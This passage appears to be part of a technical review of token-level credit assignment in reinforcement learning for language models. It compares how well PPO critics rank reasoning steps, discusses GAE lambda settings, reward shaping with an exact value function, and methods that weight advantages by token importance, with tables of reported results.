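A common remedy is to report explained variance, 1 − Var(G − V)/Var(G), where G is the reward-to-go that the response earned. It is 1 for a perfect critic and 0 for a constant forecast. This removes the scale, but it still favours shares over a terminal reward. Suppose scores average 6, roughly as in the dialogue task, with an invented standard deviation of 1. Under equal shares, a critic that uses only the average score and the position gets an explained variance of 0.90, because most of the variation in its targets is the predictable decline along the response. With a terminal reward, the same critic gets 0. Computing explained variance separately at each position would fix this.

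A better comparison uses a quantity that means the same thing under every scheme. When the rewards are score differences, adding Φ(s_t) to the critic's forecast gives a forecast of the final score. Rewards that are shares of the finished response's score have no such conversion, but one can compare the advantages with a reference obtained by sampling many continuations from the same partial response and averaging their final scores. The critic's ranking of alternative next steps needs the same reference, because a critic trained on equal shares could rank its own rewards-to-go perfectly and still assign a higher value to a longer response that scores no better.

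### Critics checked against repeated rollouts

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of check on PPO with a terminal reward of 1 for a correct mathematical answer and 0 otherwise. At each reasoning step of a sampled solution, they had the policy finish the problem 256 times and took the success rate as the true value. With a 7-billion-parameter model on the MATH competition dataset, the critic's estimate was within 0.05 of that rate for only a minority of steps early in training, and the proportion gradually rose to 65%. The critic often gave high values to steps with a low success rate and low values to steps with a high one.

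They then sampled five possible next steps from the same position and checked which one the critic rated highest. For most of training, it picked the best step about as often as a random choice would. Noise in the reference cannot explain this, because an estimate from only nine rollouts did much better on the same test.

The same critics had an explained variance of 0.7 to 0.9, which would normally count as well trained. Both results can be true because problems differ widely in difficulty. Suppose the policy solves half the problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that outputs 0.95 or 0.05 for the whole response, depending only on the problem, has an explained variance of 0.81 but cannot tell a good step from a bad one. In text, the advantage depends on that distinction, so a redistribution paper that reported high explained variance would still not show whether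 its critic could tell good steps from bad ones.

The critic's error also grew along the response. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memory, while later steps vary too much for that. The growing error fits badly with Huang and colleagues' description of a trained critic as close to a per-token reward model, though their task was writing short summaries scored by a learned model.

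*VinePPO* also contains the best evidence that fixing the critic is worthwhile. It replaces the critic with the average reward of nine rollouts from each step, gives every token of the step the change in that average, and keeps all other settings as tuned for ordinary PPO. Test accuracy rose on both mathematics datasets. The 7B model passed PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer updates and about 1.5 times less wall-clock time, including the time for the extra rollouts. The reward was still given only at the end of each response, so better estimates of each step's value improved PPO without any change to the reward.

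### Tracking changes in value

A more recent test measured only whether the critic gets the direction of change right. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems and estimated the success rate from 128 continuations at each of nine points along each response. In one response, the false claim that x = 0 is the only solution cut the success rate by 0.99, while the PPO critic's forecast rose by 0.04. Across all responses, the critic's forecast moved in the right direction 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

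At λ = 1 with a terminal reward, the change in the critic's forecast between two neighbouring tokens equals the difference between their advantages. A critic that gets these changes wrong gives relatively more credit to the worse token. The reward model's score differences are supposed to supply the information that such a critic lacks.

Wang and colleagues supply it by changing the critic. For a right-or-wrong reward, the value of a partial response is the probability of success, and by Bayes' rule each new token adds a fixed amount to its log-odds:

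log-odds after the token − log-odds before = log [ P(token | success) / P(token | failure) ].

Their critic outputs one number per position, sums the numbers so far and converts the sum into a probability. It learns only from the final outcome. This resembles redistribution inside the critic, because the token-level increments add up to a forecast, but the critic learns them from the policy's own successes and failures instead of taking them from a frozen reward model.

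| | PPO | With the cumulative critic |
|---|---|---|
| Average maths accuracy, Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.6% | 41.6% |
| Average maths accuracy, Qwen3-8B-Base | 37.5% | 45.9% |

These are large gains from a change to the critic alone, but the measured improvement in the critic is less impressive. When Wang and colleagues froze the policy and trained different critics on it, the new design got the direction right 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic trained on the same loss. During full training, the gap was about 4 to 7 percentage points.

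They also report that the sign of the advantage agreed with the rollout reference 15 to 20 points more often. Some of that gain may come from bounding the forecast. At λ = 1 the advantage is R − V, and when R is 0 or 1, any forecast strictly between those values gives the right sign, unless one standardises the advantages before comparing. An ordinary critic can output values outside that range. An ablation with a bounded ordinary critic improved on PPO but stayed below the cumulative version, so the bound explains only part of the gain in accuracy.

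### λ for the critic and λ for the policy

When the critic cannot rank steps, a λ near 0 is risky and λ = 1 is better, because the critic's errors then add noise but no bias. Kazemnejad and colleagues searched λ values between 0.95 and 1 for their PPO baseline and found 1 best. They cite the same finding from Trung and colleagues (2024) and Ahmadian and colleagues (2024). Their *VinePPO* method uses the one-step change in value between reasoning steps, which corresponds to λ = 0 at the level of steps, and it outperforms the PPO baseline. The best λ therefore depends on how good the value estimates are.

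PPO also uses λ in two places, the critic's targets and the policy's advantages, and nothing forces the two values to be equal. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) traces PPO's failures on long chains of reasoning to two problems, a badly initialised critic and a reward signal that decays before it reaches early tokens. It proposes training the critic on the initial policy's responses before PPO starts, and computing the two kinds of λ separately. *VAPO* (2025) adopts both remedies, with λ = 1 for the critic's targets, so that every position is trained toward the real outcome. For the policy, it also makes λ depend on the response's length. Its ablation on the 2024 AIME gives a sense of the sizes:

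| Configuration | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5 |
| Full method without critic pretraining | 11 |
| Full method without separate λ values | 33 |
| Full method without length-dependent λ | 45 |
| Full method | 60 |

The critic's initialisation mattered most. *VAPO* attributes degraded performance and collapsed response lengths to initialising the critic from the reward model, which has a different training objective. This is relevant to redistribution because such a critic gives the same initial advantages as using score differences as token rewards with a zero critic. The failure is the nearest available measurement of what raw prefix scores do at the start of training on long reasoning, and it is discouraging. It may not occur with every reward model, and a copied critic can also drift during training, unlike a frozen Φ.

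Pretraining the critic would remove this harm under score differences as well, because the critic would learn to subtract Φ before the first policy update. But it would also remove most of the benefit.

The size of *VAPO*'s gains is less certain than their direction. *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) notes that no public code reproduces the results. Its reimplementation on Qwen3-4B improved quickly, then stalled after about 200 steps because the policy became too deterministic too early. Keeping only the length-dependent λ worked better. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, *VAPO* averaged 32.0% against PPO's 34.6% on the 4B model, and 37.6% against 37.5% on the 8B model. *VAPO*'s own PPO baseline, which scored 5, was probably an unusually bad run that left a lot of room for improvement.

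*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) gives the length rule explicitly. For a response of L tokens,

λ = 1 − 1/(αL),

so the last one-step error reaches the first token with a weight of about e^(−1/α), whatever the length. With α = 0.4, the value that worked best there, the weight is about 0.08.

| Response length in tokens | 50 | 150 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ from the rule | 0.95 | 0.983 | 0.9975 | 0.9997 |
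| Weight at the first token, λ from the rule | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Weight at the first token, λ = 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.0005 | below 10⁻²⁰ | below 10⁻²⁰ |

For a 50-token response, about the length of the Reddit summaries, the rule gives the common default of 0.95. For the film reviews of 140 to 160 tokens, on which terminal-reward training collapsed in Chan and colleagues' experiments, it gives about 0.983. That value would have given the first token roughly the same share of the score as in the 50-token reviews, where training was stable. A different λ may therefore have solved the same problem as redistribution.

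In the same study, a fixed λ of 0.99 for the policy fitted the training problems fastest, but validation performance then declined markedly. Training with λ = 1 was slower but showed no such decline. The length rule gave the best compromise, but it makes λ depend on the finished length, and so on tokens the policy has yet to write. Later errors, weighted by this λ, therefore need not average to zero even with an exact critic. The resulting bias is probably much smaller than the bias from equal shares, but nobody seems to have measured it.

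### Shaping with the exact optimal value

In language-model training the ideal potential is unknown, so a bad reward model is always a possible explanation for a disappointing result with score differences. Wong and Campajola (2026), in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, avoided this problem by using a trading game with a known solution, which gives the best action and the optimal value V* for every state. PPO plays a broker who buys and sells to manage the inventory that clients' orders create, over 5,000 steps per episode.

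They used V* as the potential, so the expected shaped reward is zero for the best action (ignoring limits on trading speed) and falls with the squared distance from it. This is probably about as informative as a dense reward can be, because a learner that maximized only the immediate reward would find the optimal policy.

The experiment compared five policies trained with the original reward to five trained with the shaped one, in pairs that shared initial weights and market paths. Shaping raised the mean payoff by 1.57 (95% interval −5.00 to 8.14), and three of the five pairs improved. Ordinary PPO finished roughly 6 to 7 below the optimum in this setting, so the average gain was perhaps a quarter of the gap and could easily be chance. With this much variation between seeds, it would take about 45 pairs for the interval around an effect of 1.57 to exclude zero. The effect could be useful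 or harmful, but the experiment does rule out that a perfect potential reliably closes PPO's gap to the optimum.

One likely reason is that shaping made the per-step reward noisier, raising its spread by about 75%. In the game, random market moves change the next state, and the shaped reward depends on V* of that state, so it varies with those moves. Text has no such moves, so part of the difficulty should disappear for language models, although an erratic prefix score can also add noise.

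The critic had the same weakness as the critics in mathematics. Its explained variance was 0.93, but when Wong and Campajola compared two nearby actions in 120 states, it ranked the better one higher 51.7% of the time. In the 71 states where simulation clearly separated the two actions, it did so 49.3% of the time.

In another of their tests, multiplying the reward by 100 lowered the payoff in all five seeds, by 29 on average, and cut the critic's explained variance to 0.42. The trainer standardised the advantages, so the harm must have come mainly through the critic and its gradients. This supports the earlier concern about whitening token rewards.

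### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies varies λ or compares critic initialisations both with and without redistributed rewards. Neither Chan and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report a sweep of λ, and the language-model work on λ and critic initialisation used only terminal rewards. In the closest experiment, Müller and Kudenko varied the starting values under reward shaping, but they used a table of Q-values on a grid. They derive a condition for a useful first update that compares the shaped reward with (1 − γ) times the initial value. At γ = 1 that product is zero, so a constant offset in the critic affects only the final token's one-step error. This suggests that, for text, an initial critic matters mainly for how its forecasts differ between positions.

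A first experiment could test the critic claim with little compute by keeping the policy frozen, as Wang and colleagues did. It would train identical critics on the same responses, some with the terminal reward and others with score differences, using λ = 1 for the targets. Adding Φ to the second group's predictions makes both groups predict the final score, so both could be compared with the mean reward-model score of a few hundred rollouts from each position. The experiment should also test how well each critic ranks five alternative next steps, since a critic could have excellent explained variance and still rank them no better than chance.

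Full training runs would then cross the reward scheme with two values of λ for the policy and three starting critics. The derivations give a prediction for the difference between score differences and the terminal reward in each case:

| Starting critic | Policy λ = 0.95 | Policy λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs zero | Largest difference, helpful only if Φ predicts the final score | Different noise, same expected update |
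| Copied from the reward model | Score differences count Φ twice and probably do worse | Different noise, same expected update |
| Pretrained on the same rewards it will see in PPO | Almost none | Almost none |

That is 12 combinations, or 60 runs with five seeds each. Judging by the trading game, five seeds may be too few, so it makes sense to start with the top-left and bottom-left cells. Each comparison should be at equal KL divergence. If score differences still did clearly better in the bottom row, the cause would have to be something the algebra leaves out, such as a frozen reward model helping the critic keep up as the policy changes.

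The same experiment should include equal shares as a third scheme, without fixing response length. Their benefit over the terminal reward should shrink as λ rises or the critic improves, but their effect on response length should remain.

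## Experiments that weight the advantage instead of the reward

Weak critics are one reason much of the 2026 work on token credit leaves the reward unchanged. These methods compute one advantage A for the whole response and multiply it by a weight for each token. The weights don't enter GAE or the critic's targets, and most of the methods have no critic.

Several of them fit one formula. The advantage of token t is

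A_t = A · [(1 − b) + b · m_t],

where m_t is the token's importance divided by the average importance in the response, and b is the share of the advantage that follows importance. At b = 0 every token gets A, as in standard GRPO. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, use this form inside PPO and also clip m_t. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, and Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MEMCALIB*, use it in variants of GRPO, with a separate A for each of several rewards. Lafuente-Mercado (2026), in *ARCA*, sets b to 1 and makes the weights sum to 1 instead of averaging 1.

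P2T, the method of Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, adds to the advantage instead of multiplying it. A process reward model scores each reasoning step, and a token in a step with reward R_s gets

r_i = R_s + η · share_i · R_s, and then A_i = A + α r_i,

with η = 0.5 and α = 1. The shares add up to 1 within a step. They come from an estimate of how much the step's reward would change if a padding token replaced token i, which takes one backward pass through the reward model.

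### One response by both routes

This example uses the earlier four-token response, with the same critic forecasts (0.5, 0.8, 0.4 and 1.5) and attention shares (0.4, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3), but with a score of 1.0 instead of 2.0. With λ = 1 and the prompt's forecast as the baseline, the response-level advantage is 0.5. Where the shares are used as rewards, the table assumes a critic that forecasts the expected score times the share still to come. For P2T, tokens 1 and 2 form one step with a reward of 0.8, and tokens 3 and 4 form another with a reward of −0.6.

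| Token advantage | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal reward with critic | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | −0.50 | 0.80 |
| Shares as rewards, with critic | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.30 | −0.15 | 0.77 |
| Shares as weights that average 1, b = 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 2.00 |
| Shares as weights that average 1, b = 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 2.00 |
| Shares as weights that sum to 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
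| P2T | 1.62 | 1.38 | −0.22 | −0.28 | 2.50 |

The critic predicted 1.5 before token 4 and the response got 1.0, so both reward-level rows penalise that token. The weighted rows give it the second-largest credit in the response. Multiplying a single advantage by non-negative weights can't give tokens in the same response opposite signs, so no token in a good response can lose probability. P2T can penalise part of a good response, but in practice only a whole step at a time.

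This undercuts part of the theory in *S2T-RLHF*. Chen and colleagues argue that splitting the reward stops all tokens from moving in the same direction and makes the size of the update less dependent on length. Their argument uses the reward-to-go of the split rewards, but their implementation multiplies one advantage by weights, so neither conclusion follows for the implementation.

The total update depends on how a method normalises the weights. Weights that average 1 leave the total at four times 0.5. Clipping can lower it. For example, if the importances are 3.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 and the limit is 2, the average weight falls to 0.65. Lafuente-Mercado makes the weights sum to 1 so that long responses do not dominate the update. Like the equal gradient weights described earlier, this favours short right answers and long wrong ones.

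The routes also differ in whether a token gets credit for the shares of later tokens. Suppose the reward model had attended to the tokens with shares of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3. With shares as rewards, token 1 would still have an advantage of 0.5, because its reward-to-go includes every later share. With shares as weights, its credit would fall from 0.80 to 0.20. With weights, an opening "Yes" that determines the rest of an answer gets extra credit only if the importance signal marks it as important. In P2T, a later step's reward is never passed back to an earlier step, which gets credit for later success only through A.

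Cutting this path also removes the length bias that reward-to-go creates when a finished response's score is split into shares. If stopping and continuing lead to the same score, both choices get the same advantage A, and equal weights leave A unchanged.

### What a critic would have supplied

Unequal weights can still bias the update. Suppose the text so far is good enough that the response will score 0.5 above the group's average whichever of two tokens comes next. The first token would get an importance of 0.4 and the second 1.6. At b = 1 their credits are 0.2 and 0.8, so training makes the second more likely although the two are equally good. After a poor start, with A = −0.5, training would favour the first. Plain GRPO gives both tokens the same credit, so its effect on the update cancels on average, as a baseline's does.

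A critic would fix this if it made a forecast for each position and the trainer subtracted that forecast before applying the weight. Both credits would then average zero. Chen and colleagues allow a value estimate as the baseline, but their formula subtracts it once for the whole response. How much the critic-free methods lose depends on what a critic would have predicted. A critic that estimated only the prompt's difficulty would add nothing, since the group's average already contains that.

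Lafuente-Mercado accepts that weighting biases the gradient, but suggests that this bias may be milder than a critic's because the value of a partial text is hard to estimate. That is plausible given the measurements in mathematics, but the experiments in *ARCA* don't test it because they don't include a critic.

### When the importance signal degenerates

*ARCA* concerns policies trained with LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains small adapter layers. It argues that LoRA keeps the policy close to the reference model, so importance signals taken from the policy's output probabilities mostly reflect the frozen model or tiny numerical differences. After normalisation, the token weights may become nearly uniform or concentrate on a few tokens. *ARCA* instead proposes measuring importance by the distance between the network's last-layer states with the adapter on and off.

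Lafuente-Mercado trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on competition mathematics with GRPO for 100 steps and tested it on 200 problems. The effective share of tokens is 1/(T Σ w_t²), which is 100% for uniform weights.

| Weights | Effective share of tokens | Accuracy, single answer | At least one of four answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 100% | 62.0% | 67.5% |
| How unlikely the token was | 5.2% | 52.0% | 65.0% |
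| Drop in uncertainty after the token | 7.3% | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Change from the reference model | 5.5% | 56.5% | 67.0% |
| Adapter distance | 33.4% | 59.0% | 68.0% |

The three output-based signals put nearly all the credit on a small fraction of the tokens. The experiment does not show that LoRA causes this, because it has no comparison run without LoRA. Language models predict most tokens in fluent text with near certainty, so a weight based on unlikeliness would be concentrated on a few tokens in almost any model.

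Uniform weights gave the best single-answer accuracy. With 200 problems the standard error is about 3.4 points, and each method had only one training run, so only the 10-point drop for unlikely tokens stands out. The policy's adapter does not affect prefix scores and attention shares from a separate, frozen reward model, so they avoid the problem *ARCA* describes.

### Several rewards, each with its own tokens

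The strongest results for advantage weights come from tasks with several rewards, because there positive weights can raise the probability of some tokens in a response and lower that of others, which they cannot do with a single reward. Suppose a model writes a database query in the right format, with an advantage of 0.7 for format, but the query returns the wrong result, with an advantage of −0.9. Without weights, every token gets 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. With b = 0.5, importances of 3 and 0.2 become weights of 2 and 0.6. A formatting tag with importance 3 for format and 0.2 for the result then gets 0.7 × 2 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.86, while a wrongly chosen column with the opposite importances gets −1.38.

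For each reward, Zhai and colleagues feed the policy its own response twice, once with the information the checker uses (such as a reference query or an error message) and once without it. A token's importance for that reward is the distance between the two next-token predictions. Their baseline, GDPO, normalises each reward separately but gives all tokens the same total.

| Database queries, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Average accuracy |
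|---|---|
| GDPO | 71.55% |
| Separate weights for each reward | 73.15% |
| One set of weights for all rewards | 72.56% |
| Separate weights, shuffled within the response | 71.03% |

The shuffled run is a good control because it keeps the same weights and the same total credit. The gain disappears in that run, so the benefit comes from which tokens get the credit. The gain was largest in instruction following, which has five to thirteen rewards per prompt. It was 2.4 and 3.2 points on IFBench, which tests constraints not included in training. On tool calling, which has two rewards, the final result was close to GDPO's, although the model learned the format much faster. The replay adds new information because the reference answer shows the policy where its response went wrong, whereas an ordinary reward model scores prefixes without a reference answer.

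Cao and colleagues apply a similar idea to assistants that receive stored memories about a user. Each memory is meant to be ignored, to give limited support or to control the answer, and a language-model judge labels how the response actually used it. Each of the nine combinations of intended and actual use has its own reward. To find the relevant tokens, the method deletes the memories in question and measures how the probability of each token in the same response changes.

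Cao and colleagues also add a safeguard that the other methods lack, by using token weights only when the reward and the advantage have the same sign and otherwise spreading the credit evenly. In a group where every response misuses a memory, the least bad one has a negative reward but a positive advantage. Concentrating that advantage on the tokens responsible for the mistake would reinforce it.

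On Qwen3-8B their calibration score, where 100 means that every memory had exactly the intended influence, was 79.5, compared with 72.3 for GDPO. On the other two models the gains over the best baseline were under 2 points. An ablation on Qwen3-8B compared tokens with sentences, and the size of the probability change alone with a version that also used its direction:

| Calibration score | Size only | Size and direction |
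|---|---|---|
| Credit by sentence | 76.6 | 78.2 |
| Credit by token | 74.7 | 79.5 |

Chen and colleagues base their method on the claim that sentences are a safer unit than tokens when the reward is noisy. The results in the left column support this claim, but those in the right column do not. The best unit seems to depend on how good the signal is. Wu and colleagues got the opposite result on direction, with a signed version of P2T doing worse than one that used only the size of each token's influence. But their signed version flips the reward itself, while Cao and colleagues use direction only to choose the tokens.

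GRPO with P2T raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 48.0% to 53.8% on average over seven mathematics benchmarks, and the other text models gained between 2.5 and 9.4 points. But the GRPO baseline's reward used only the correctness of the final answer, so these gains include the whole benefit of adding a process reward model. The token shares probably contribute little. In a 100-token step the average share is 0.01, which with η = 0.5 changes the step's reward by half a percent. Only a few very influential tokens would get noticeably more than their neighbours.

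### Where the KL penalty goes

If the KL penalty is included in the response's score before the weighting, the weights spread it across all the tokens instead of leaving it on the token that caused it. Suppose that only token 2 of the four-token response departs from the reference model, and that its penalty is 0.032. With weights of 1.6, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, token 1 receives a penalty of 0.051 and token 2 receives 0.013.

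A KL penalty in the loss applies to the right token, but it does not scale with the weights, so a token with half the average weight has twice the effective KL coefficient. At b = 0.5, no token's weight falls below half the average for any one reward, so the effective coefficient at most doubles. This is much less than the factor of 200 that equal shares produce at the end of a 200-token response.

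| | Trainer | KL penalty | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| S2T-RLHF | PPO | Coefficient 0.15, position in the code unclear | Plain PPO, attention shares, Shapley shares |
| ARCA | GRPO | None in the objective or settings | Uniform and output-based weights |
| Relevance weights | GRPO variant | In the loss for database queries, in the reward for tool calls, none for instructions | GRPO, GDPO, other reweighting methods, self-distillation |
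| MemCalib-RL | GRPO variant | None in the formulas for rewards and advantages | Supervised training, self-distillation, GRPO, GDPO |
| P2T | GRPO | Coefficient 0.001, probably in the loss | GRPO with the outcome reward, other token-level rewards |

The KL setting in *S2T-RLHF* is ambiguous in another way. Chen and colleagues list a KL coefficient of 0.15 and later describe 0.1 as a stricter constraint. A smaller coefficient would loosen the constraint, so 0.15 may instead be a limit on the KL divergence.

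### The one comparison with redistributed rewards

Of the five, only *S2T-RLHF* reports a comparison with known redistribution methods under PPO. Chen and colleagues compare it with the attention shares of Chan and colleagues and with SCAR, which splits the score according to Shapley values.

They compute their own weights in two stages. First they delete one word at a time from each sentence, up to three times, and use the changes in the reward model's score to estimate an influence vector for the sentence. A bargaining formula turns these vectors into sentence shares. If the vectors are orthogonal, each sentence's share is proportional to the length of its vector, so a harmful sentence gets as much weight as an equally influential helpful one. Then a small network, trained together with the policy, divides each sentence's share among its tokens. With the loss as printed, this network can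 improve its result on a good response by favouring tokens to which the policy already gives high probability, which has little to do with quality. Pretraining the network did not help.

GPT-4o-mini judged pairs of answers. The table gives wins and losses for S2T-RLHF, with ties making up the rest.

| Policy model | Against plain PPO | Against attention shares | Against SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1 to 28.4 | 50.9 to 31.8 | 45.6 to 35.3 |
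| Qwen3-4B | 56.8 to 29.8 | 50.9 to 31.5 | 46.3 to 35.6 |

The margins suggest that both redistribution methods also beat plain PPO here, though pairwise preferences don't have to be transitive. For the main model, Gemma-2-9B, a larger reward model served as judge on five datasets and preferred attention shares to S2T-RLHF on two. At a high learning rate, the training reward fell below zero with attention shares and with SCAR but not with S2T-RLHF. Chen and colleagues attribute this to noise in fine-grained credit, but they present the result as a single illustrative run.

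These results do not show which route is better. The paper does not explain how it used the attention shares and Shapley shares in PPO, so they may not have passed through GAE. Even if they did, the comparison changes both the shares and the route. Using the same attention shares as rewards in one run and as weights on the advantage in another, with the same critic and KL penalty, would isolate the effect of the route.
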